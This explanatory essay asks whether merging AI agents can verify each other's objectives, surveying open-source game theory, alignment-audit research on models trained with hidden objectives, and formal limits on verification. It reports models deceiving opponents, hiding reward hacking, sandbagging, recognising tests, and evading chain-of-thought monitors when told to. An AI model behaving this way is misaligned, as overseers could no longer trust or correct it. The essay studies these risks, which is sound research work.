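Open-source game theory also assumes that both players know the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they know from the start that mutual cooperation gives each of them a payoff of 2, and each need only find out whether the other will cooperate. Two agents planning a merger lack this knowledge because the payoffs depend on their objectives, which are part of what they are trying to verify.

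FairBot's code never refers to the payoffs, so it would behave the same way if the payoff table were wrong. It tries to prove that the opponent will take the action labelled "cooperate", regardless of what the opponent's owner hopes to gain by it.

Suppose the two delegates in the river valley each submit a program to control the handover. Each program transfers its side's resources if it can prove that the other program will do the same. The programs are short and readable, and hardware confirms that they are the ones running. Neither delegate can then take the other's resources while keeping its own. But if the trust's delegate has misreported U2, both proofs still succeed and the successor receives the wrong objective. The proofs also don't show that the successor, once built, will pursue the agreed sum.

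The programs do not settle the delegates' shares either. Lin and colleagues note that conditional programs can sustain any feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure for itself. In the river valley, these outcomes include farming one third of the land and farming two thirds. The cooperative's delegate could submit a program that accepts only if s is at least 0.6, and the trust's delegate one that accepts only if s is at most 0.5. There would then be no merger, even though both programs were perfectly readable.

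The methods of open-source game theory let agents verify what a program will do in a specified game, which can help them enforce a merger once they have agreed on its terms. To choose those terms, they still have to learn what the program's owner wants and how well that owner would do without a deal.

### Language models that submit programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field. Language models can now write and read such programs. Because learned weights are hard to interpret, an agent can instead submit a short program to act for it and keep its network private.

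Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand such programs. They collected 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0 per cent accuracy on code with comments removed and strategy names disguised, and 84.2 per cent on code with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

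These scores suggest that the models followed the logic of the code and didn't just recognise famous strategies. Newer models may well do better, but o4-mini misjudged about one disguised program in eight, on a question about a single, very simple opponent. An agent that used such a model in place of FairBot's proof search would lose the guarantee that nobody can exploit it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi-K2, a model from Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of programming in each run. Before writing a new program, an agent could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far. Each agent was given one of three instructions: maximise its payoff, do so without deception, or do so using deception where it helped.

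The deceptive agents wrote more programs that tried to exploit or mislead their opponents, but did not score much higher than those opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

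The feature of this experiment most relevant to merging is that the agents' objectives were in their prompts, which an opponent could not see even by reading every line of the Python. All the agents used the same model, and only their prompts gave them different aims. After the first round, the programs also relied less on reading each other's code, as the agents adapted to what had happened in earlier rounds. Agents that merge have no earlier rounds to learn from. The deceptive agents' modest scores also come from small games in which a victim could respond in the next round.

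Lin and colleagues used o4-mini as an approximate interpreter, which read an opponent's code and judged how to respond without proving anything about it. Two agents took turns, and on each turn the model received the other agent's program, wrote a reply, tested it in the game, and revised it using the error messages and scores.

In three simple coordination games, the agents quickly reached the best possible result. They did less well in a game where both had to stand beside a piece of food and collect it at the same moment. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average was unstable and fell in the later stages. The players shared interests in all four games, so neither had any reason to write misleading code. Lin and colleagues justify showing an agent its opponent's full code by citing settings like these, where deception brings no benefit, and self-play in games of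 pure conflict.

### When inspection reveals only part of a program

Agents will often know something about each other without being able to read everything. They might know that they come from the same company, or be able to send each other test questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. They are partly interested in preventing cooperation, because AI systems that developers use to check one another's work could cooperate by concealing each other's faults.

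Their main theorem about partial transparency covers the case where each player can always replace its program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers. If each player submits a single program without randomising, the only stable outcomes are those that are also stable in the original game without readable code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect.

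Suppose two programs cooperate and A replaces its program with one that defects but looks the same to B. B's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and A's payoff rises from 2 to 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore not stable.

An inspection can therefore reveal a great deal about an agent and still be useless for enforcement. If an agent disclosed its size, its training data and its answers to a thousand questions, but could alter its behaviour at the handover without changing any of these, its counterpart would have no more protection than if it had seen nothing. The theorem does not cover inspections that detect some changes and miss others, which is probably the usual case. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether greater transparency always makes cooperation easier, because better information changes how the programs behave.

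They studied partial transparency by calculating the equilibria among eight programs. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that an inspection removes, so 0 means the inspection reveals nothing and 1 means it identifies the program exactly. They also varied how cautious the programs were. A program with caution 0.8 cooperates only if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency is at least 80 per cent. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was stable.

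| Caution | Inspection of behaviour | Inspection of code structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful programs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation at or above these thresholds, and none did below them.

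The last row follows almost directly from the set-up. Unless the inspection identifies the opponent exactly, every program remains possible, including the one that always defects, so a program that requires certainty never cooperates. The other figures depend on the choice of eight programs and on an assumption about pairings whose outcome nobody has proved. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but there is no longer a single clear threshold. A transparency of 0.48 also has no obvious equivalent for a neural network, since identifying one of eight known programs is very different from understanding billions of learned weights.

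The link between caution and transparency applies more easily to a merger. Suppose B would get a payoff of 0.2 on its own, 0.5 from an honest merger and nothing if A betrayed it. B gains on average from merging if it is more than 40 per cent sure that A is honest. If B would get 0.45 on its own, it must be more than 90 per cent sure. An agent with little to gain from merging therefore needs a much more revealing inspection than one that is doing badly alone.

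## How well can an objective be read from learned weights today?

An alignment audit is a structured attempt to find out what objectives a trained model is pursuing. Researchers test these audits by giving a model a hidden objective or behaviour and checking whether auditors who don't know what it is can find it. Auditors often succeed, but their success depends heavily on how the researchers trained the model. In a 2026 comparison of 13 sets of auditing tools, the best set found the hidden behaviour 58 per cent of the time.

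### What an auditor can examine

An auditor can start by putting the model in many situations and recording what it does, which requires no access to the learned weights. However, two different objectives can produce the same behaviour in every situation the auditor tries.

An auditor who has the learned weights can also examine activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, these change with every word. The auditor can record the activations, or alter them and see how the output changes.

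Many language models also write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest evidence to read, but it may leave out what led to the answer. Training data shows what the developer rewarded, which suggests what to look for, but the network may have learned something else.

An agent that wants to expose as little as possible would let its counterpart see only its behaviour. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works under this restriction. The auditor puts the same questions to the target and several comparable models, then uses statistical tests to find subjects on which the target's answers stand out. The method can confirm a bias the auditor already suspects on a chosen subject, but it does not list all the target's biases. The results also depend on which comparison models the auditor picks. In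 the river valley, the cooperative's delegate could use such a method to check whether the trust's delegate is unusually keen to flood farmland during a drought, but only if it thought to ask about droughts.

### Turning activations into a claim about a goal

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares a model before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular purpose. The study's auditor has both versions but has never seen the fine-tuning data.

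The auditor runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens (words or pieces of words), it records the activations halfway through the network. It then subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averages the differences over all the samples. The resulting list of numbers for each position represents what the fine-tuning changed.

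The auditor can interpret these numbers in two ways. It can find the words in the model's vocabulary that they match most closely. It can also add a multiple of them to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning introduced. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the closest words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with altered activations wrote about tripling one's risk and doubling one's return.

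Minder and colleagues gave these clues to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to infer the objective. The agent formed hypotheses and tested them by sending the same prompts to both versions of the model. It concluded that the fine-tuning data was about speculative investing and that the model had a strong bias towards risky strategies, even outside finance. An automated grader with access to the correct answer gave this conclusion 5 out of 5. With a small model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the agent recognised technical writing about baking but scored only 3.

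The team repeated the exercise with 33 fine-tuned models. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, agents with the activation evidence did more than twice as well at identifying the broad objective and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

This method needs the earlier version of the model, which a counterpart may not have or may refuse to hand over. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method that works on a single model. They call it the Jacobian lens, and it gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score:

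scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the network. J is a table of numbers giving the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change in h on the network's final activations for the current token and later ones. W is the network's last step, which converts final activations into a score for each token. The other two operations only rescale the numbers. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations make the model more likely to write at some point, even if it never does. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens gave high scores to "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

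Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One tried to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For that model, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

An auditor who saw the word "secretly" would know where to look further, but not what the model was pursuing or what it would give up to get it, both of which a merger partner needs to know. Gurnee and colleagues also describe limits of the lens. In its basic form it covers only concepts that a single token can express, its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and it cannot translate most of what the network represents into words.

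A third approach compares a model with other models. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a Mistral model and a Qwen model three small hidden objectives each: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers set aside the activity explained by features shared by a panel of reference models and searched the rest. They found features that were 5 to 22 times as active when the model displayed the hidden objective. Suppressing these features stopped the model from pursuing the objective and left its other answers unaffected.

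Being able to switch an objective off is strong evidence that the researchers had found the right features. But they already had prompts that brought out each objective, and they made sure that no reference model shared it. An auditor examining an unfamiliar agent would have neither advantage. If the reference models had the same objective as the target, comparing them would probably not reveal it.

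### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model with a hidden objective and others try to discover it. In a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They used documents to teach the model about reward hacking, then trained it further to conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

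In a later game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked auditors to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Access to behaviour alone was again not enough. Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect from outside because it can look exactly like a lack of skill.

Human auditors are expensive, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore had AI agents audit the model from the 2025 game, and the agents also found its hidden goal. But one model provides little evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models to audit.

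The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in certain situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from 40,000 documents describing it. The researchers then used either a weaker or a stronger form of further training to teach every model not to admit to its behaviour when asked.

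The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one other tool. Each investigation ended once the agent had written 25,000 tokens (a little under 20,000 words). The agent then listed ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination of target and tools 16 times.

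| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

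The three most successful tools change the form of the conversation. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a question. The auditor can also have the target write the user's next message, or can supply the first words of the target's answer and let the target continue. The helper model writes many different inputs for the tool and returns all the results together.

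None of these three tools requires the learned weights, so an agent reluctant to disclose them could keep them on its own computers and let its counterpart send raw text to the model. The counterpart would then have to trust that the model answering was the one that controls the resources.

Success rates varied widely around the 58 per cent average. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents, text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average across tools was 22.2 per cent. Nine of the twelve tools did worse there than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

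### When a good tool doesn't help

Tools that produce relevant evidence do not always lead the agent to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often leave a useful tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When agents could write the start of the target's answer, they often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

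A tool can also distract an agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that didn't, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri. When the researchers altered a target's activations to make it more honest, it often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

Most importantly for a merger, an agent may have the evidence and still fail to draw the right conclusion. One target hard-coded the expected answers into its programs so that they passed a set of tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features, picked out a feature closely related to this hidden behaviour, which represented the input and output formats of programming problems. But the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Coming up with a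 hypothesis is much harder than checking whether evidence fits it.

The same kind of tool was valuable with another target, which was sceptical of regulation only when the subject was AI. Using chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about them, and succeeded in 8.

More capable auditors may close some of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available even when they published, and 25,000 tokens is very few for a decision about everything an agent owns. But repeating an audit with the same tool would not help much, since the failures are not random. Using chat alone, the auditor identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in only 17. Petri's transcripts raised the figure for deference to 41 but lowered the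 one for animal welfare to 37. An auditor would therefore gain more by adding different tools.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A chain of thought could spare an auditor much of this work. If the trust's delegate wrote out its reasons for every decision, the cooperative's delegate could search them for undeclared aims. This works only if the written reasoning includes the considerations that matter.

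Evidence from September 2026 suggests that monitoring a model's chain of thought is becoming less dependable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

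These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That distinction is reassuring for a developer whose model has no reason to hide anything, but much less so in a merger, where an owner may want its agent to hide something and can tell it to. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

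New network designs could reduce this evidence further. Astra uses a looped transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that Astra's own reasoning had become harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

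### Auditing a rival

A real counterpart would be harder to audit than these test models, because researchers had given each test model a single behaviour in a short burst of training. Minder and colleagues suspect that the clear traces they found are a form of overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to a narrow set of examples. When they removed the traces from the activations, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, as this explanation predicts. The traces also mostly disappeared when the training data was more varied. An objective that a network acquired gradually, over a long and varied training run, might not leave such clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues list the same problem among the limitations of their own models.

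The auditors in these experiments were also stronger than their targets. GPT-5 examined models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and Haiku 4.5 is considerably newer and more capable than Llama 3.3. Two agents considering a merger may be evenly matched, or the weaker one may have to audit the stronger.

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, and the auditor knew it. The auditor had ten guesses and a grader who knew the answer, so it never had to decide which guess was right or whether there was anything to find. The cooperative's delegate would have no grader. If its audit ended with ten suspicions about the trust's delegate, it would have to decide for itself which of them, if any, justified calling off the merger.

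Suppose agent B is 80 per cent sure that agent A is honest, and B's audit never accuses an honest agent. If the audit catches 58 per cent of dishonest agents, a clean result raises B's confidence to about 90 per cent. If it catches 22 per cent, a clean result raises B's confidence only to about 84 per cent. If B is doing badly alone and needs only 40 per cent confidence, as in the earlier example, it could have merged without an audit. If B has little to gain from merging, it needs more than 90 per cent, so the better audit leaves it on the borderline and the worse one is not enough.

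The audits also looked for much less precise facts than a merger requires. An auditor succeeded by reporting that a model favoured Russia's interests, without saying by how much. In the river valley, the successor's choice can depend on whether the trust's delegate values two thirds farmland at 0.5 or 0.6. None of these tools was built to measure an objective that precisely.

### What a developer can conclude about its own model

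A developer has its model's learned weights, training data and earlier versions, and it can test the model for as long as it likes. A rival lacks these advantages, so the developer's assessment of the model's objective gives a good idea of the most that a rival could learn with current methods.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model got the best scores so far on an automated audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios. Outside evaluators also tested it before release, including METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that the alignment testing still has limits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend, as "low".

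This is a graded judgement that new evidence can change. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 had moved the same rating from "very low" to "low" because incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity evaluations had increased uncertainty. If full access to the learned weights had been enough to establish what the models would do, such incidents would have added little information.

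Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with more than 60 pages on misalignment in high-stakes settings. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". The claim is based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

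A rival that received only the learned weights could repeat much of the alignment assessment. It would have far less evidence for the other three, because they rest on years of the developer's records. The report also relies on safeguards that would limit the damage if a model were misaligned, such as monitoring its use inside the company. Agents that have merged have handed over the means to restrain their successor, so they depend more on having judged its objective correctly.

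The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. To measure this, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated audit. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model's internal recognition of a test was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 36 per cent of the transcripts for Opus 5.5 scored 6 or more, as did 43 per cent for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it makes the behaviour better or worse.

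In some of Gurnee and colleagues' evaluations, the Jacobian lens gave high scores to words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations from the activations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had not shown before. An auditor with the learned weights can at least run this experiment, whereas one that sees only behaviour cannot tell whether the agent would behave as well if it were not being observed.

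Outside readers have also questioned such assessments. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the systems evaluating the model came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A rival's own models would be less likely to share them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, although he tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is still low. Neither claims to have shown that the models are unsafe.

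### Is there one objective to find?

An audit can identify an agent's objective only if the agent has one. Clifton's warning that some trained systems may act on a mix of heuristics instead of an objective applies directly to language models, whose behaviour can change greatly with the situation. One hidden behaviour in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* separates misalignment that depends on context from misalignment that affects everything a model does, and warns that the context-dependent kind may be harder to find than expected.

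A model can have a single objective even if its behaviour varies with context. One that flatters only Anthropic's researchers might have a stable aim, such as winning their approval. An auditor can describe any pattern of choices with a utility function if the function can treat every change of circumstance as a different outcome. But such a function would only list what the agent had already done. The cooperative's delegate needs a description short enough to predict what its counterpart would want in a drought that neither has seen.

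Some evidence suggests that models have dispositions that carry over between situations. The model trained to give risky financial advice also recommended taking risks on other subjects, so narrow training had changed a more general disposition. Gurnee and colleagues found that training a model as an assistant gives it a fairly persistent point of view. When the model played another character, the lens showed it marking its lines as fictional. When the researchers made it begin an answer that went against its usual preferences, the word "but" appeared in the readout.

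They also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This suggests that at least some of the values a model can state also affect what it does, but it does not show that those values form a consistent ranking of outcomes.

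Developers' reports also leave this open. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has a heading that claims "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals". That description fits either a model with a coherent, harmless goal or one with no coherent goal. The difference hardly matters to a developer worried about sabotage, but two merging agents need a definite objective to write into their successor.

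An agent's objective can also depend on the instructions its model receives. The AuditBench models that learned a behaviour from documents showed it when a prompt told them they were PRISM-4, the fictional model in the documents. In the programming games of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents with different aims ran on the same learned weights. An auditor who reads only the weights may therefore learn what a model could pursue under many instructions, but not what this agent is pursuing now.

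An auditor could look for a stable objective by having a copy of the agent choose between gambles. Suppose the cooperative's delegate asks a copy of the trust's delegate to choose between farming two thirds of the valley for certain and a gamble with probability p of all wetland and otherwise all farmland. If U2 is as the table gives it, the copy should switch to the gamble once p passes 0.5, however the question is worded. If it switches at 0.4 with one wording and at 0.6 with another, the auditor has found a range for the switching point instead of a single number. With equal shares, the successor farms one third of the valley if the true switching point is below 0.55, and two thirds if it is above. Whether a third of the valley is farmed would then depend on how the question was worded, even though nobody had lied.

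## Are there limits that better inspection tools cannot remove?

Better tools and more capable auditors could fix some of the failures of today's alignment audits. But mathematicians and computer scientists have proved limits that hold for any tool. These results concern what an algorithm can decide at all, how long the decision would take, and whether the evidence fits only one objective. Each rests on assumptions that may not apply to two agents planning a merger.

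### No checker works for every program

Suppose the cooperative's delegate had a checker that could read any program and always correctly predict whether it would ever flood the whole valley. The trust's delegate could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, floods the whole valley if the checker predicts it won't, and leaves the valley alone otherwise. The checker would be wrong whichever answer it gave, so no such checker can exist.

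Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version of this result in 1953. It covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They imagine a judge function that accepts or rejects each output of a model, and conclude that no algorithm can determine, for every possible model, whether the judge would accept every output.

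Rice's theorem does not rule out checking any particular program. For example, a one-line program that prints "no" clearly never floods anything. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes gives no answer, such as FairBot's search for a proof.

The theorem also assumes computers with unlimited memory and running time. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stops. If its input has L bits, a checker can run it on all 2^L possible inputs, as Melo and colleagues point out. This always gives an answer, but it can take far too long. An 80-bit input holds only ten characters of plain text but has about 1.2 × 10^24 possible values. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 38 million years.

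An AI agent usually runs its network in a loop, feeding earlier outputs back in, so it may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Two merging agents could similarly ask only what their successor would do in its first thousand decisions. An algorithm could in principle compute the answer, but agents that give up their resources permanently also care about later decisions.

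Real computers have finite memory, so in theory an algorithm can always work out what they will do. However, Melo and colleagues argue that fully examining a finite computer takes a much bigger one, which would mean that two evenly matched agents cannot fully examine each other.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. An algorithm can check any single finite system, but the check may take impractically long. Gumbau Mezquita therefore disputes the claim in the title of the journal version of Melo and colleagues' paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be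 safe after it next modifies itself.

The result about self-modification matters if the merging agents expect their successor to keep improving itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, which seems too strong. A program that alternated forever between two versions, each proven safe, would never stop changing but would still be provably safe. The theorem rules out a single test for all self-modifying systems, but not a successor that accepts only changes that come with a proof.

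Melo and colleagues would rather build systems that have the desired property by design. Engineers can start with components that provably have it and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an endless variety of systems that need no further test. Engineers can also put a filter on a network's output. Whenever the judge function rejects the network's choice, the filter substitutes a default that the judge accepts. The two delegates could use a filter to ensure that at least one third of the valley remains farmland. They would not need to understand the network behind the filter, but they would need to define exactly what counts as farmland.

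### How the number of cases grows

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. If an auditor knows which units are active, the network reduces to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But different inputs activate different units.

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two ReLUs, P and Q. P receives x, Q receives −x, and the network outputs P's value minus Q's. An auditor can check four cases to prove that the output always equals the input.

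| P | Q | When this happens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x is positive | x |
| Inactive | Active | x is negative | x |
| Inactive | Inactive | x is 0 | 0 |
| Active | Active | Never | None |

Each additional unit doubles the number of cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases, twenty give about a million, and 300 give about 2 × 10^90. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver that treats each unit as an either-or choice may end up considering every case.

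*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. An auditor can quickly confirm that a given input breaks a property by running the network, but deciding whether any such input exists is much harder. A method that always decided this quickly would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

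NP-completeness implies that probably no method is fast on every network, but many networks may still be easy. In the small example, P and Q can never both be active, so a solver that detects this can skip the case where both are active. Katz and colleagues wrote a program called Reluplex that reduces the work by splitting a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

The Reluplex paper reports tests on 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. One property limited the score that a network could give to the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this property for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. In those 41 proofs, it split a unit about 37,000 times on average, far fewer than the roughly 2 × 10^90 on/off combinations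 of 300 ReLUs.

The time also depended on the range of situations the proof had to cover. Katz and colleagues tested whether small changes to an input could alter a network's advice. For one input, allowing changes ten times as large raised the proof time from 6 seconds to about four hours.

A large language model has millions of units and can read long documents, and a merger partner would want a guarantee that covers a vast range of situations. Verification software has improved since 2017 and will probably keep improving. But if most computer scientists are right that no fast method solves every case of an NP-complete problem, there will always be some networks that the software can't verify in a practical amount of time.

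Proofs of this kind also need a precisely stated property. Katz and colleagues could state theirs because "clear of conflict" is one of the network's five outputs, but a language model has no output that measures how much weight its objectives give to a wetland.

An auditor can instead look for a circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard this is in multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network that also forms part of modern language models. One task is to find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output on its own as the whole network does for one input. A network with n neurons has 2^n possible subsets, and the problem is again NP-complete. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input belongs to a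 class of problems that most computer scientists believe is harder still. The difficulty remains even if the network has few layers or the auditor accepts a circuit that is only close to the smallest.

An auditor can do some less ambitious searches quickly. One finds neurons that respond strongly to every text in one set and weakly to every text in another. Another finds a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and contains at least one essential neuron, by removing neurons one at a time until the behaviour changes and then putting the last one back. This circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing, and it may not match the network on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why some circuits that pass researchers' tests do not describe the network in general.

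These results also concern the worst case. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence suggests otherwise. A merger partner needs to predict what its counterpart would choose, and it could do that with a large, untidy circuit instead of the smallest one if the circuit remained accurate in new situations.

Deliberate concealment makes inspection harder. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a hostile developer can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection will find.

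### Different objectives behind the same behaviour

An auditor with unlimited time and a complete record of an agent's behaviour may still be unable to determine the agent's objectives. Researchers study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and the agent tries to maximise the total, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

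*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There is always more than one such function. A reward of zero at every step, for example, makes every policy optimal.

Suppose the valley is either all farmland or all wetland. Each year the trust's delegate can flood the farmland or leave it, and nobody has the equipment to drain a wetland. The delegate might get a reward of 1 for every year that ends with the valley as wetland, or it might get a reward of 1 each time farmland becomes wetland, perhaps because donors pay the trust for each restoration. In both cases, a reward counts for 10 per cent less with each year of delay.

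| Situation | Plan | Value if it wants wetland | Value if it wants restorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, no pumps | Flood now | **10** | **1** |
| Farmland, no pumps | Flood next year | 9 | 0.9 |
| Wetland, with pumps | Leave it wet | **10** | 0 |
| Wetland, with pumps | Drain and flood in alternate years | 4.7 | **4.7** |

Without pumps, both reward functions lead the delegate to flood the valley immediately. It then has no further choices to make, so its complete behaviour fits both. Now suppose the cooperative owns pumps that can drain the valley in a year, and a merger gives them to the successor. If the trust's delegate was rewarded for wetland, its part of the successor's objective favours leaving the valley wet. If it was rewarded for restorations, its part favours draining the valley every other year so the successor can flood it again.

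Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about a reward function remains even with unlimited data of various kinds. They found that this ambiguity is mostly harmless if the auditor only wants to choose good actions in the same environment, because the reward functions that fit the evidence usually recommend the same actions there.

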